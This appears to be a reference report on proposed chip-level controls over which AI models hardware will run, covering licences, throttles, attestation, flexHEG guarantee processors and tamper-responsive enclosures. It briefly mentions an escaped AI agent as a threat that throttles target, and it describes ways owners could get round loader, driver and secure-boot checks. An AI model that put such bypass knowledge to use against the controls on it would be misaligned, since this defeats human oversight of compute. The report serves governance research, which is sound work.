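# Hardware controls on which AI models a chip will run

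## How a chip runs a model and where a check could sit

Hardware controls on AI models are proposed chip features that would let a chip run some models and stop it from running others. A model here is a trained neural network. Releasing one mostly means sharing a file of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that make up the network. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once someone has a copy, the developer cannot recall or change it.

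Some researchers have therefore turned to the hardware. Running a trained model, called inference, takes a fast chip if the model is large. This is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which few companies make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on the fact that people can easily copy data and algorithms around the world, whereas chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a handful of firms dominate. Like most work on the subject, the paper focuses on training the largest models in data centres. Some of the proposals carry over badly to a person running a downloaded model at home.

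### From a file on disk to an answer

To run a model, a program on the computer's ordinary processor (the CPU, or "host") opens the model file, reads the weights and has the graphics card compute with them. According to *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Nvidia researchers, the host reserves memory on the card, copies data into it, launches programs called kernels and reads back the results. Each kernel is a routine that thousands of threads execute at the same time. In a language model, most of the work is multiplying large tables of weights (matrices) by the numbers that represent the text so far. The result is a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The host program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

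The driver sits between the host program and the card. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces what it does on Nvidia cards. When the host program asks to copy some weights, for example, the closed-source part of the driver, which runs inside the host program, translates the request into hardware commands and writes them to a buffer. It adds an 8-byte entry to a queue, giving the address and length of that batch of commands, and then writes to a register on the card called the doorbell. The card then fetches the commands and passes them to its copy or compute engine. The rest of the driver, whose source Nvidia opened in 2022, runs with the operating system's privileges. It sets up the memory mappings beforehand, but the commands do not normally pass through it.

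Simple arithmetic settles which models fit on which cards. The memory that the weights take up is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

where a parameter is, for this purpose, one weight. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB at 16 bits each. Quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, brings that down to 15 GB at 4 bits. Bryngelson (2026), in *ANEForge*, a software package for programming Apple's AI processor, reports the same ratio on a small scale: a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights shrinks from 33.6 MB to 8.4 MB. The formula gives a floor, because the card also needs working memory for the conversation.

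Speed has a ceiling. To produce a token the card must read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A card that reads 1,000 GB a second can therefore run the 15 GB model at no more than about 67 tokens a second for one conversation, and somewhat slower in practice. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so their maximum speed is proportionally higher, though all the weights still have to fit in memory.

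### Why the card has no notion of a model

The card receives blocks of numbers at certain memory addresses, along with kernels that multiply whatever is stored at the addresses they receive. Nothing on that path identifies the model. A kernel that works for one model works equally well for any other with the same layout, including a copy altered by fine-tuning, the further training that changes a model's weights and behaviour. Approving the kernels would therefore not determine which weights the chip uses.

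Lindenmeier and colleagues note that the GPU runtime, the software layer that launches kernels, does not check that it is launching the intended kernel. Nvidia's GPU memory also does not separate code from data, so the card can execute what a program has written into an ordinary data buffer. The researchers give the example of a robot that carries several vision models. An attacker on the host replaces the obstacle detector with another of the robot's own models, which reports "no obstacle" on most inputs. Both models are genuine, so a check that each kernel is unmodified would not detect the swap. They propose recording each launch and the place in the host program that requested it, then comparing the record with a policy on which kernels may run from there. The design assumes that the operating system and driver are trustworthy, which is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider but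 not when the control is meant to restrain the machine's owner.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a scheme for checking AI treaties in which the operator who loads a workload declares whether it is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights. The operator has to declare this because the chip can't work it out unaided.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

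Every proposal for a model check uses some of the same few security techniques, most of which are already common elsewhere. A hash is a short number computed from a file. It changes if any bit of the file changes, so a device can compare two hashes instead of two 15 GB files. A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key approved certain data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A regulator or company could sign the hash of a model's weights, and a device anywhere could then confirm the approval without contacting the signer.

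At start-up, a device with secure boot loads only firmware that its maker has signed. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on the chip beneath the operating system and the driver. An old version with a known flaw would still have a valid signature, so rollback protection keeps a version number in secure memory and prevents the device from loading older firmware. The chain of checks must begin with a component that no earlier component has checked, called the root of trust.

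Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, checks its firmware at startup. A small processor on the chip verifies Nvidia's signature on the code for a second one, the GPU System Processor, which manages the card. Some boards also have a separate security controller that starts before both. By contrast, according to *FAARM* (2025), the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs loads the firmware from an ordinary system folder, and nothing authenticates it before it runs.

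Attestation gives another party a signed statement of what the device is and what software it has loaded. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each H100 at manufacture, and the key that signs the card's reports derives from secrets like this one. The report that Gu and colleagues examined has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as the firmware or its configuration. A verifier compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia, and any mismatch means the card is not in its expected state.

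A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter by software. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, protects that memory against tampering, and provides attestation of the software at launch. Nvidia's version also encrypts the link between CPU and GPU. These protections are meant to let a cloud customer use a machine without trusting the company that runs it. O'Gara and colleagues note that controls on models reverse this arrangement, because the user becomes the possible attacker. At home, the user usually owns the machine and has unlimited time to tamper with the hardware, and no remote party requests an attestation.

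### Four places for a check

The easiest place for a check is the software on the host, including the driver, where the whole file is available in its original order, with its name and format attached. Thistle's *secure model verification*, vendor documentation for small devices that run AI, describes the simplest form, in which a loader verifies the signature on the model file and aborts if the check fails. This protects a device maker against tampering by others but does little against the owner, who can install a different loader. Nvidia's driver isn't much of a barrier either. Yan and colleagues modified the open part of it to pause each batch of commands and read it. They also sent copy commands to the card without going through CUDA, Nvidia's standard programming interface. They did this to measure performance, but a user could bypass a check in the closed part the same way.

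Firmware is harder to replace, because a chip with secure boot runs only firmware signed by its maker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores and that the GPU System Processor has full access to the rest of the chip, including the memory controllers. A firmware check could therefore in principle read the weights once they were loaded, but they would appear as blocks of memory without the file's labels. The maker would have to write or at least sign the check, and outside auditors would struggle to confirm what code on a proprietary chip does.

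A check could also be a circuit in the chip itself, since signals that never leave the silicon are the hardest to intercept or fake. Chips already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers, but they exist for debugging. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the user can reset these counters, and propose meters that the user cannot reset. A count of operations would give very little information about which model was running, so a model check would need a circuit that reads the weights. New circuits can only go into new chips, and Petrie and Aarne guess that adding them to all the leading designs would take one to four years.

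The remaining option is a separate component beside the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing a server's network card or management controller, or adding a device in a spare expansion slot that reads the accelerator's memory directly. The guarantee processor in their flexHEG design can take this form. An add-on can go into existing machines, and a small dedicated processor is easier to audit than a whole GPU. However, the data may pass through other components before reaching it, and a skilled attacker could falsify the data there. The data available to the add-on also depends on where it sits. A network card in a data centre handles the traffic between many GPUs working on one task, but a home computer with a single graphics card produces no such traffic. A power meter can help to distinguish types of workload, but nobody has proposed identifying a particular set of weights from the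 electricity it uses.

### Restricting who, where, how much and which

The term "controls on chips" often covers four kinds of restriction: on who may use a chip, where it may be used, how much computing it may do, and which model it may run. An operating licence, a signed and expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down, mainly restricts who may use it. Location checks, meant chiefly for exported chips, restrict where it may be used. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limiting the amount of computing with licences that run out after a set amount of computation, and with caps on how many chips can work together. None of these requires the chip to recognise anything about the model, so the holder of a valid licence could run any weights until the allowance ran out.

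This report covers only the last question, which model may run, and it has received the least attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two versions. In one, "workload approval", a verifier signs off each job in advance and the chip works only with a valid signature. This would take an estimated two to five years, and making it robust on existing hardware "could be very difficult". The other is a firmware update that confines chips to approved functions, such as training only models that an international authority has cleared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The seven enforcement mechanisms range from export controls to off-switches inside the chip, and none is a chip that recognises models. The closest is a cloud company declining to deploy an unlicensed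 model for a customer, which is a business decision and has no counterpart on a private machine.

Ansari's distinction between verification and enforcement matters as much as the choice of restriction. Verification proves what a chip ran, either during the work or afterwards, while enforcement stops the chip from running something else. Computer security has long made the same distinction for ordinary programs, as Lindenmeier and colleagues explain. One family of techniques records a program's path and reports it to a remote party, who decides what to do, while another blocks a forbidden step immediately. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne write that trusted execution environments make it difficult to falsify a record of what ran but leave the operator free to run other software that keeps no record.

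Verification suits a data centre that has agreed to inspection, because somebody reads the reports and can act on them. Nobody inspects a home computer, so only enforcement would change what happens there. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two by having the authority renew a chip's licence only after receiving evidence of compliant use. One advantage of on-chip enforcement for the user is that the chip need not send any information to a regulator. But the chip has to decide correctly every time, with nobody available to correct a mistake.

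### What chips on sale check today

There is no sign, as of late 2026, that any general-purpose AI chip on sale checks which weights it loads. The attestation report that Gu and colleagues describe for the H100 covers the card's firmware and configuration. Systems that attest to the weights do so in software. In one design in *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server program inside a trusted execution environment hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The verifier can trust the hash because the hardware attests to the server program and anyone can read that program's source. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) takes a similar approach, hashing the weights once at start-up and reusing the result for every later answer. Both designs let a verifier check which weights were loaded, but neither prevents the GPU from running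 different ones.

Other recent work treats the capability as not yet built. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls it an open challenge to make chips attest to the identity of the models they run, partly because the software and hardware are proprietary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) states that full governance on the chip itself "is not yet available for most hardware". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require accelerators in the most sensitive facilities to verify a signature on all the code they execute, down to individual operations. This future requirement covers code, but a model's identity lies in its weights.

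The closest example in ordinary consumer products is the Apple Neural Engine, the AI processor in recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. A system service called aned compiles and signs every program for it. According to *Security and isolation* in the ANE Guide, which outsiders wrote by reverse engineering the system, the operating system's driver then checks the signature and validates the model file on disk, while the engine's own firmware checks only that the program is well formed. The signature proves that Apple's compiler produced the program, whatever model it contains, because aned signs what the user gives it to compile. Bryngelson's package uses aned to run image classifiers, a text encoder and parts of an image generator, with no special permission from Apple and with the system's protections switched on.

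One chip on the market, the Taalas HC1, needs no check on which model it runs because the weights are built into the silicon. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, at close to 17,000 tokens a second. At 4 bits per weight the model would take up 4 GB, so an ordinary card would have to read 68,000 GB a second from memory to match that speed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) places hardwiring at the far end of a range of ways to bind weights to hardware, beyond encrypting them so that only certain chips can use them. The owner can still fine-tune the built-in model with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

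## Operating licences that switch a chip on and off

An operating licence is a small file that allows a chip to do a limited amount of work. It is the simplest enforcement design, because the chip only has to verify a signature and count the work done. The chip can check the licence without any connection, so the design is commonly called "offline licensing". A licence could control which models a chip runs only through the conditions that an authority attached to renewal.

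### From export controls to a firmware update

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted foreign sales of advanced AI chips. It also asked for technical ideas to support such rules. Two American think tanks published licensing designs in January 2024, both aimed mainly at smuggled or diverted chips.

O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts to RAND's design: the licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. Ansari reports that the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence runs out. If that limit applied to memory traffic, the card in the earlier example would slow from at most 67 tokens a second with a 15 GB model to about one token every second and a half. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions in Intel processors,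 is a commercial precedent.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes the other design, a dedicated security module that blocks the chip unless it has a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a legally required verification. CNAS intended the design for data-centre chips and saw a use for limited versions on consumer graphics cards only if those cards came under export controls. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work, mostly on protection against tampering.

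*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. The chip needs firmware verification and rollback protection, which stop the owner from loading firmware without the licence check. It also needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and which the owner cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's public description implies that the H100 has all three features, though Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free.

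A licence in this design contains the ID of one chip, a serial number and a number of clock cycles, the basic ticks of the processor. A regulator signs it. At start-up the firmware looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip ID and a serial number higher than any it has accepted before. It records the serial number, adds the cycles to the chip's allowance and lets the chip work normally while the allowance runs down. At zero the chip halts until it finds another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.41 GHz, the clock speed of Nvidia's older A100, that gives

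10^15 ÷ (1.41 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 709,000 seconds,

or a little over eight days of continuous use.

Petrie thought this would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. But according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), offline licensing does not exist on current hardware, and manufacturers cannot add it to chips that lack certain firmware. Ansari lists it among the mechanisms that still need research and development. The idea has some political support. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), the US congressman Foster proposed time-limited chip licences as a measure against smuggling.

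The weak point of the firmware version is its memory of used licences. If the owner could restore an earlier state of that memory, one licence would work for ever. Petrie suggests recording each licence in fuses on the chip, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, in which case the regulator would have to issue fewer, larger licences. Alternatively, the chip could keep no record and send a new request containing random data each time it starts. Petrie built the next design around this option.

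### Thousands of locks on one chip

If firmware alone checks the licence, one successful physical attack could unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block works independently and controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right.

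1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number meant for one use only.
2. The chip outputs the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authoriser, the party that holds the signing key. This could be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce and returns the licences to the chip.
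4. Each block checks its licence against a public key wired permanently into the circuit, then raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Every operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip's results become useless.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence, because each licence works only with the nonce it was issued for. A nonce could repeat only by chance. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, receiving two licences per block per day, would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences in five years. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is around 10^-25. The wired-in key is public, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it out of the silicon.

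Petrie chose a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal fails to arrive, because an authority has no reliable way to send an "off" command. The chip may be in an unknown place, without an internet connection and behind shielding. An owner who wanted to keep a chip running could also block the command. With a licence, the owner gains nothing by blocking communication with the chip, because the allowance still runs down, and switching the chip off and on again resets the allowance to zero.

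The circuits are cheap. A compact signature checker takes about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share of the chip is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The main difficulties are that the leading chip designers would have to agree to add the licensing blocks, the layout would become more complicated, and a defective block could disable a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong. Designing a chip takes years, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer.

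Owners would also depend on the authoriser for as long as they kept the chip. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Licences should last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. Ansari considers the main objection political, because whoever can withhold licences has power over every country that uses the chips. Some researchers would require the consent of several governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

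Petrie's main security goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, the scale a clandestine training project would need. A person running a downloaded model at home needs only one chip, so an attack too slow or expensive to repeat thousands of times could still be practical for a home user.

### Slowing a chip down instead of stopping it

Shutting a chip down completely is a harsh response to a late renewal or an unconfirmed suspicion, and it halts everything else on the machine. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues looked for ways to slow AI work while it runs. They used AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, to model an A100 running the main calculations of a language model.

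They treated prefill, the phase of inference in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, separately from decode, in which it produces the answer one token at a time. They tried ten controls and chose four, all on the path between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the GPU's cores share. The fourth acts on "shared memory", which despite its name belongs to a single core. The table gives the performance lost when each resource falls to one eighth of normal, or when the delay rises eightfold. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

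| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Lower L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer simultaneous shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | 0 |

Prefill reuses a lot of data, so a smaller cache forces the chip to fetch it repeatedly from main memory. Decode does little arithmetic on each piece of data, so any delay slows it. Slowing both phases severely would take at least two controls. The added circuits are tiny compared with a GPU, partly because they adapt mechanisms processors already have. In the simulations of prefill, performance settled at its new level within 80,000 cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond at the A100's clock speed.

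Ma and Forzani also ran six programs that were not language models, from areas such as graphics and scientific computing. The memory controls slowed these far less than language models, apart from one simulation program that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed almost everything. The memory controls could therefore slow language models while leaving most other work nearly unaffected. They could not target one particular language model, because matrix multiplications of the shapes used by DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B responded almost identically.

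These figures apply only loosely to home use. The decode simulations assumed a batch of 128 conversations, but a person at home usually has one, and the study did not test batches that small. Even with the full 80% loss, a card running at 67 tokens a second would still produce about 13, which is faster than most people read. Someone could also switch to a smaller model, which the researchers count as a success because it reduces capability. A throttle meant to make a model unusable at home would have to be closer to RAND's 1%.

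The study does not settle how anyone would know when to apply the throttle. It mainly considers an AI agent that escapes control, but also human attackers, and assumes that neither can alter the chip's circuits. Either a classifier on the chip or an outside authority that sends a signed trigger has to detect the threat. Ma and Forzani accept that an adversary may try to block the trigger, the same weakness that led Petrie to reject an "off" signal. Linking the throttle to a licence would avoid this weakness, because the chip would slow down when its licence lapsed.

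### Renewing a licence only on evidence of use

Petrie and Aarne's idea of renewing a licence only on evidence of compliant use could make licensing a way to control which models a chip runs. The chip would log a hash of each set of weights it used and sign the log. The owner would send the log with the request for a new licence, and the authority would refuse if the log showed a model it did not allow. The chip would need to keep a reliable record but would not need any rules about models, so the authority could change its policy at any time without updating the chip.

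Ansari describes a similar scheme for training, which Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Firmware periodically saves the weights during training, hashes them, and stores the hashes or sends them to a server that the inspectors trust. The inspectors then examine the logs of a sample of chips. Inference is simpler in that the weights don't change, so one hash per loaded model is enough. But the chip still has to identify which data in its memory are weights, and the log has to come from a part of the chip that the owner cannot alter.

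The record must also be complete, or an owner could report the permitted models and leave out the rest. The licence would help, because the authority knows how many cycles it has granted and would see a gap in a log that accounted for only half of them. An owner might try to fill the gap with false entries, so the log and the meter would need the same protection.

This kind of evidence comes only after a model has run. With a licence for 10^15 cycles, a banned model could run for eight days before anyone refused a renewal, producing about 47 million tokens at 67 tokens a second. A smaller allowance shortens that period but makes the owner renew more often. O'Gara and colleagues list the right size as an open question. Petrie mentions, as future work, a stricter licence that permits computation only with particular weights. The authority would then approve a model before it ran, and the chip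 would have to recognise that model.

Renewal is easy for a data centre with staff and a network connection. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes suggests that chips at isolated sites, such as military systems and industrial plants, check licences locally and that owners renew them whenever a connection or physical delivery is available. A missed check-in would restrict the chip's capabilities but not immediately shut it down. These check-ins are one of three starting rules Gomes proposes for governed hardware, none of which limits the models people may run.

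How much an offline owner at home would have to do depends on the design. To get a licence for Petrie's firmware version, the owner would only need to send the chip's ID by email or through a website, and the regulator could issue several licences in advance. That would suit someone who rarely connects, but it would also let people stockpile licences and keep using their chips after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator send more licences only after receiving a signed statement from the chip that it has used up the old ones, so the owner would still have to get in touch again.

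Owners cannot stockpile licences for the embedded version, because each licence must match a nonce that the chip generates after it powers on. A home computer switched off every night would need new licences every morning. With an internet connection, it could get them in the background. Without one, the owner would have to copy the nonces to a phone or memory stick, take them somewhere with a connection and bring the licences back before using the card. The files are small. Petrie estimates about 10 kB of nonces, although 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kB.

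If renewal also required evidence, the owner would have to send a list of the models the card had run, which a bare licence request does not contain. Petrie expects that even the nonces could make operators of isolated data centres fear that the chip was leaking data. O'Gara and colleagues warn more generally that regulators with too much information about what chips do, and too much power to restrict them, could infringe on personal freedoms.

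## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

To renew licences based on evidence of compliant use, an authority needs chips that produce evidence their owners cannot fake. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are the most developed proposal for such a chip. The design adds a guarantee processor that checks the chip's work against rules, and puts the chip and this processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. An operating licence limits how much a chip computes. A flexHEG device could also apply rules to what it computes, and authorised parties could change those rules after the device is sold.

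The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, conceived the idea and described it with three colleagues in the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*. ARIA, a British public research funder, then commissioned three longer reports, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, a report by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses treaties. All three are mainly about states and data centres.

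Dalrymple's original version would have given chip owners more privacy. The device would have enforced an agreed set of rules by itself, so no authority would have needed to know who owned a chip, where it was or what it ran. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. Many of the properties that matter, such as malicious intent, are not visible on a chip. Nobody could justify trusting a new device to be flawless before it had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. The 2025 design therefore lets the device either enforce rules or only prove to others what it has done.

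### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. It would read the data and instructions passing in both directions, along with some of the chip's internal state, and sign statements about them with a private key. An owner could then prove a limited claim, such as that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without handing over the model. The processor could also block any work that broke a rule.

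Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 cores on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, so that it can check a sample of calculations. It would also need a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and room for months of logs. The processor's maker could publish the design without revealing trade secrets, and auditors could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, because their regular structure makes hidden alterations easier to spot. A device could also carry three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority.

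Aarne and Petrie extend this last idea to rival blocs of countries. Each bloc would supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also build nested enclosures. The redundancy might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the hardware cost, but Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable. However, someone who compromised a processor could also use it to sabotage a rival's chips.

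The enclosure has to stop an owner who has tools and physical access. A tamper-evident enclosure only leaves traces for an inspector to find, so it probably needs no battery. A tamper-responsive one contains sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it, and a battery to keep them running. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this:

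- Charged capacitors could send an excessive voltage through the chip. Engineers could add these to existing products.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage, could scramble the chip's circuits. Designers would have to build these into the chip from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the surface. This is the most experimental option.

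The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from the measured properties of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure would change the measurements, so the device could no longer reconstruct its key.

In a data centre, tamper evidence may be enough, because inspectors can visit and the operator has a lot to lose. A home version would need the self-disabling enclosure. How well that enclosure would resist a determined owner is a separate question.

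Sealed enclosures make cooling and repairs difficult. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an air-cooled chip needs openings in its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with a metallised foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. Hardware also fails often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Because an operator should not open a sealed enclosure for repairs, large enclosures would have to contain spare chips. A home computer has no spares, so the owner could lose the whole card to a fault or a false alarm.

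### The interlock

The interlock version puts a component on the data path to make it harder for an attacker to falsify data on its way to the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would go through this component, or through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The processor would then need to know little about the accelerator's internal design, which would make it easier to adapt to new chips.

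The interlock could be a block on the main chip, a small chip beside it, part of the memory or a separate network component. The closer it sits to the arithmetic units, the more traffic it must handle. An H100 moves about 3,000 GB a second to and from its main memory, 900 GB a second over NVLink (Nvidia's connection between GPUs) and 128 GB a second over PCIe (the connection to the rest of the computer). Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising starting point for outside developers. Data-centre operators can already replace network cards, and Amazon's Nitro system uses them as a security boundary between customers.

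The proposal's most detailed example is a count of the operations that went into a trained model. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The interlocks would instead keep a separate count for every chip, send the whole list with each message and keep the highest value seen for each chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 MB.

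A home computer with one graphics card has no such traffic, so the equivalent place for an interlock would be the card's PCIe connection. The weights would cross that connection once, when the host loads them, followed mostly by commands and tokens. Loading is therefore the natural time to check the model.

### What encryption would cost

Interlocks would encrypt data sent between enclosures so that nobody could read or alter it on the way. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor works out which devices it has to send data to and looks up their public keys, either in a local table or by asking an external authority. The processor then generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved recipients and sends it to them, so that only those devices can read the traffic. If the authority has to approve the list of recipients, it also learns which chips are working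 together.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 by treating the encryption as if the GPU's own arithmetic units did it. The cipher, AES-256, processes data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Checking that nobody has altered the data adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit integers, so

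share of capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

| Traffic encrypted | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 × 10^9 | 6.75 × 10^13 | about 3% |
| Main memory | 3,000 × 10^9 | 2.25 × 10^14 | about 11% |
| PCIe | 128 × 10^9 | 9.6 × 10^12 | about 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's PCIe calculation contains a misprint. It uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB a second, which would give 11%, but their result of 0.5% matches the 128 GB a second they give elsewhere.

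The 3% and 11% figures measure how much circuitry or power the job needs, not how much slower a model would run. Dedicated encryption circuits could do the work more efficiently, and most of the calculation can happen before the data arrives, so the added delay could be close to zero. If the circuits were still too slow, the devices could authenticate a random sample of the blocks, without telling an attacker which ones. However, Ansari points out that nobody has published a study of how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

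The computation needed for encryption would not be an obstacle to using flexHEGs at home. For one person running a model, loading the 15 GB model from the earlier example over an encrypted connection would take about 1.1 × 10^12 operations, or roughly 0.6 milliseconds of an H100's capacity.

### Four ways to add it

Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board gives the best security and access to data. It also makes it harder to divert chips from the factory before the processor is installed. But the chipmaker has to do the integration, and this option only works for new chips.

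Retrofitting the processor as a separate component is quicker and needs less help from the chipmaker, but an attacker can more easily separate it from the chip, and the installers have to secure an extra stage of the supply chain. A retrofitted device can read the accelerator's memory through a feature that Nvidia already offers to other hardware makers. However, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects data on the GPU from the host, blocked this when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Server management modules are even easier to replace than network cards, but they sit off the main data path, so their readings are easier to falsify.

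A firmware update needs no new parts, but it is hard for outsiders to audit and cannot be more secure than the existing hardware. Attackers have defeated secure boot on some devices by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks a signature.

Software is the fastest option. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on using trusted execution environments to produce signed records of how a model was trained. This approach allows verification but not enforcement.

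Only a built-in processor or new firmware seems plausible for a home computer, because the owner could unplug a retrofitted device or ignore the software. In a data centre, an inspector might notice if someone did either. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% for any of the four methods, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% if senior decision-makers were committed.

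### Four ways to check a workload

Besides reading the data, the device has to decide whether the work complies. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to do this.

Logs for auditors build on Shavit's scheme by recording hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. At an audit, the developer supplies the full memory snapshots, along with the code and input data that explain how one led to the next. This is fairly simple to build, but it exposes confidential work and takes up skilled engineers' time. To limit the exposure, the logs could stay on the device until an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or go to regulators after a delay.

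Automatic scanning requires nothing from the developer. The device infers the kind of workload from clock cycles, power use, memory patterns and traffic between chips. Because it relies on typical patterns, it can raise false alarms and miss violations. A developer who triggers a false alarm may not want to reveal the real work to clear it, so Petrie and Aarne suggest submitting a harmless example that triggers the same alarm. An adversary who does not mind being caught can keep changing a forbidden workload until the scanner accepts it. Keeping the scanner's logic secret would help, but a state could probably discover it, and some agreements would require it to be public. Updating the scanner from time to time and rerunning it on old logs might reveal past cheating. A language model running locally could also review the logs.

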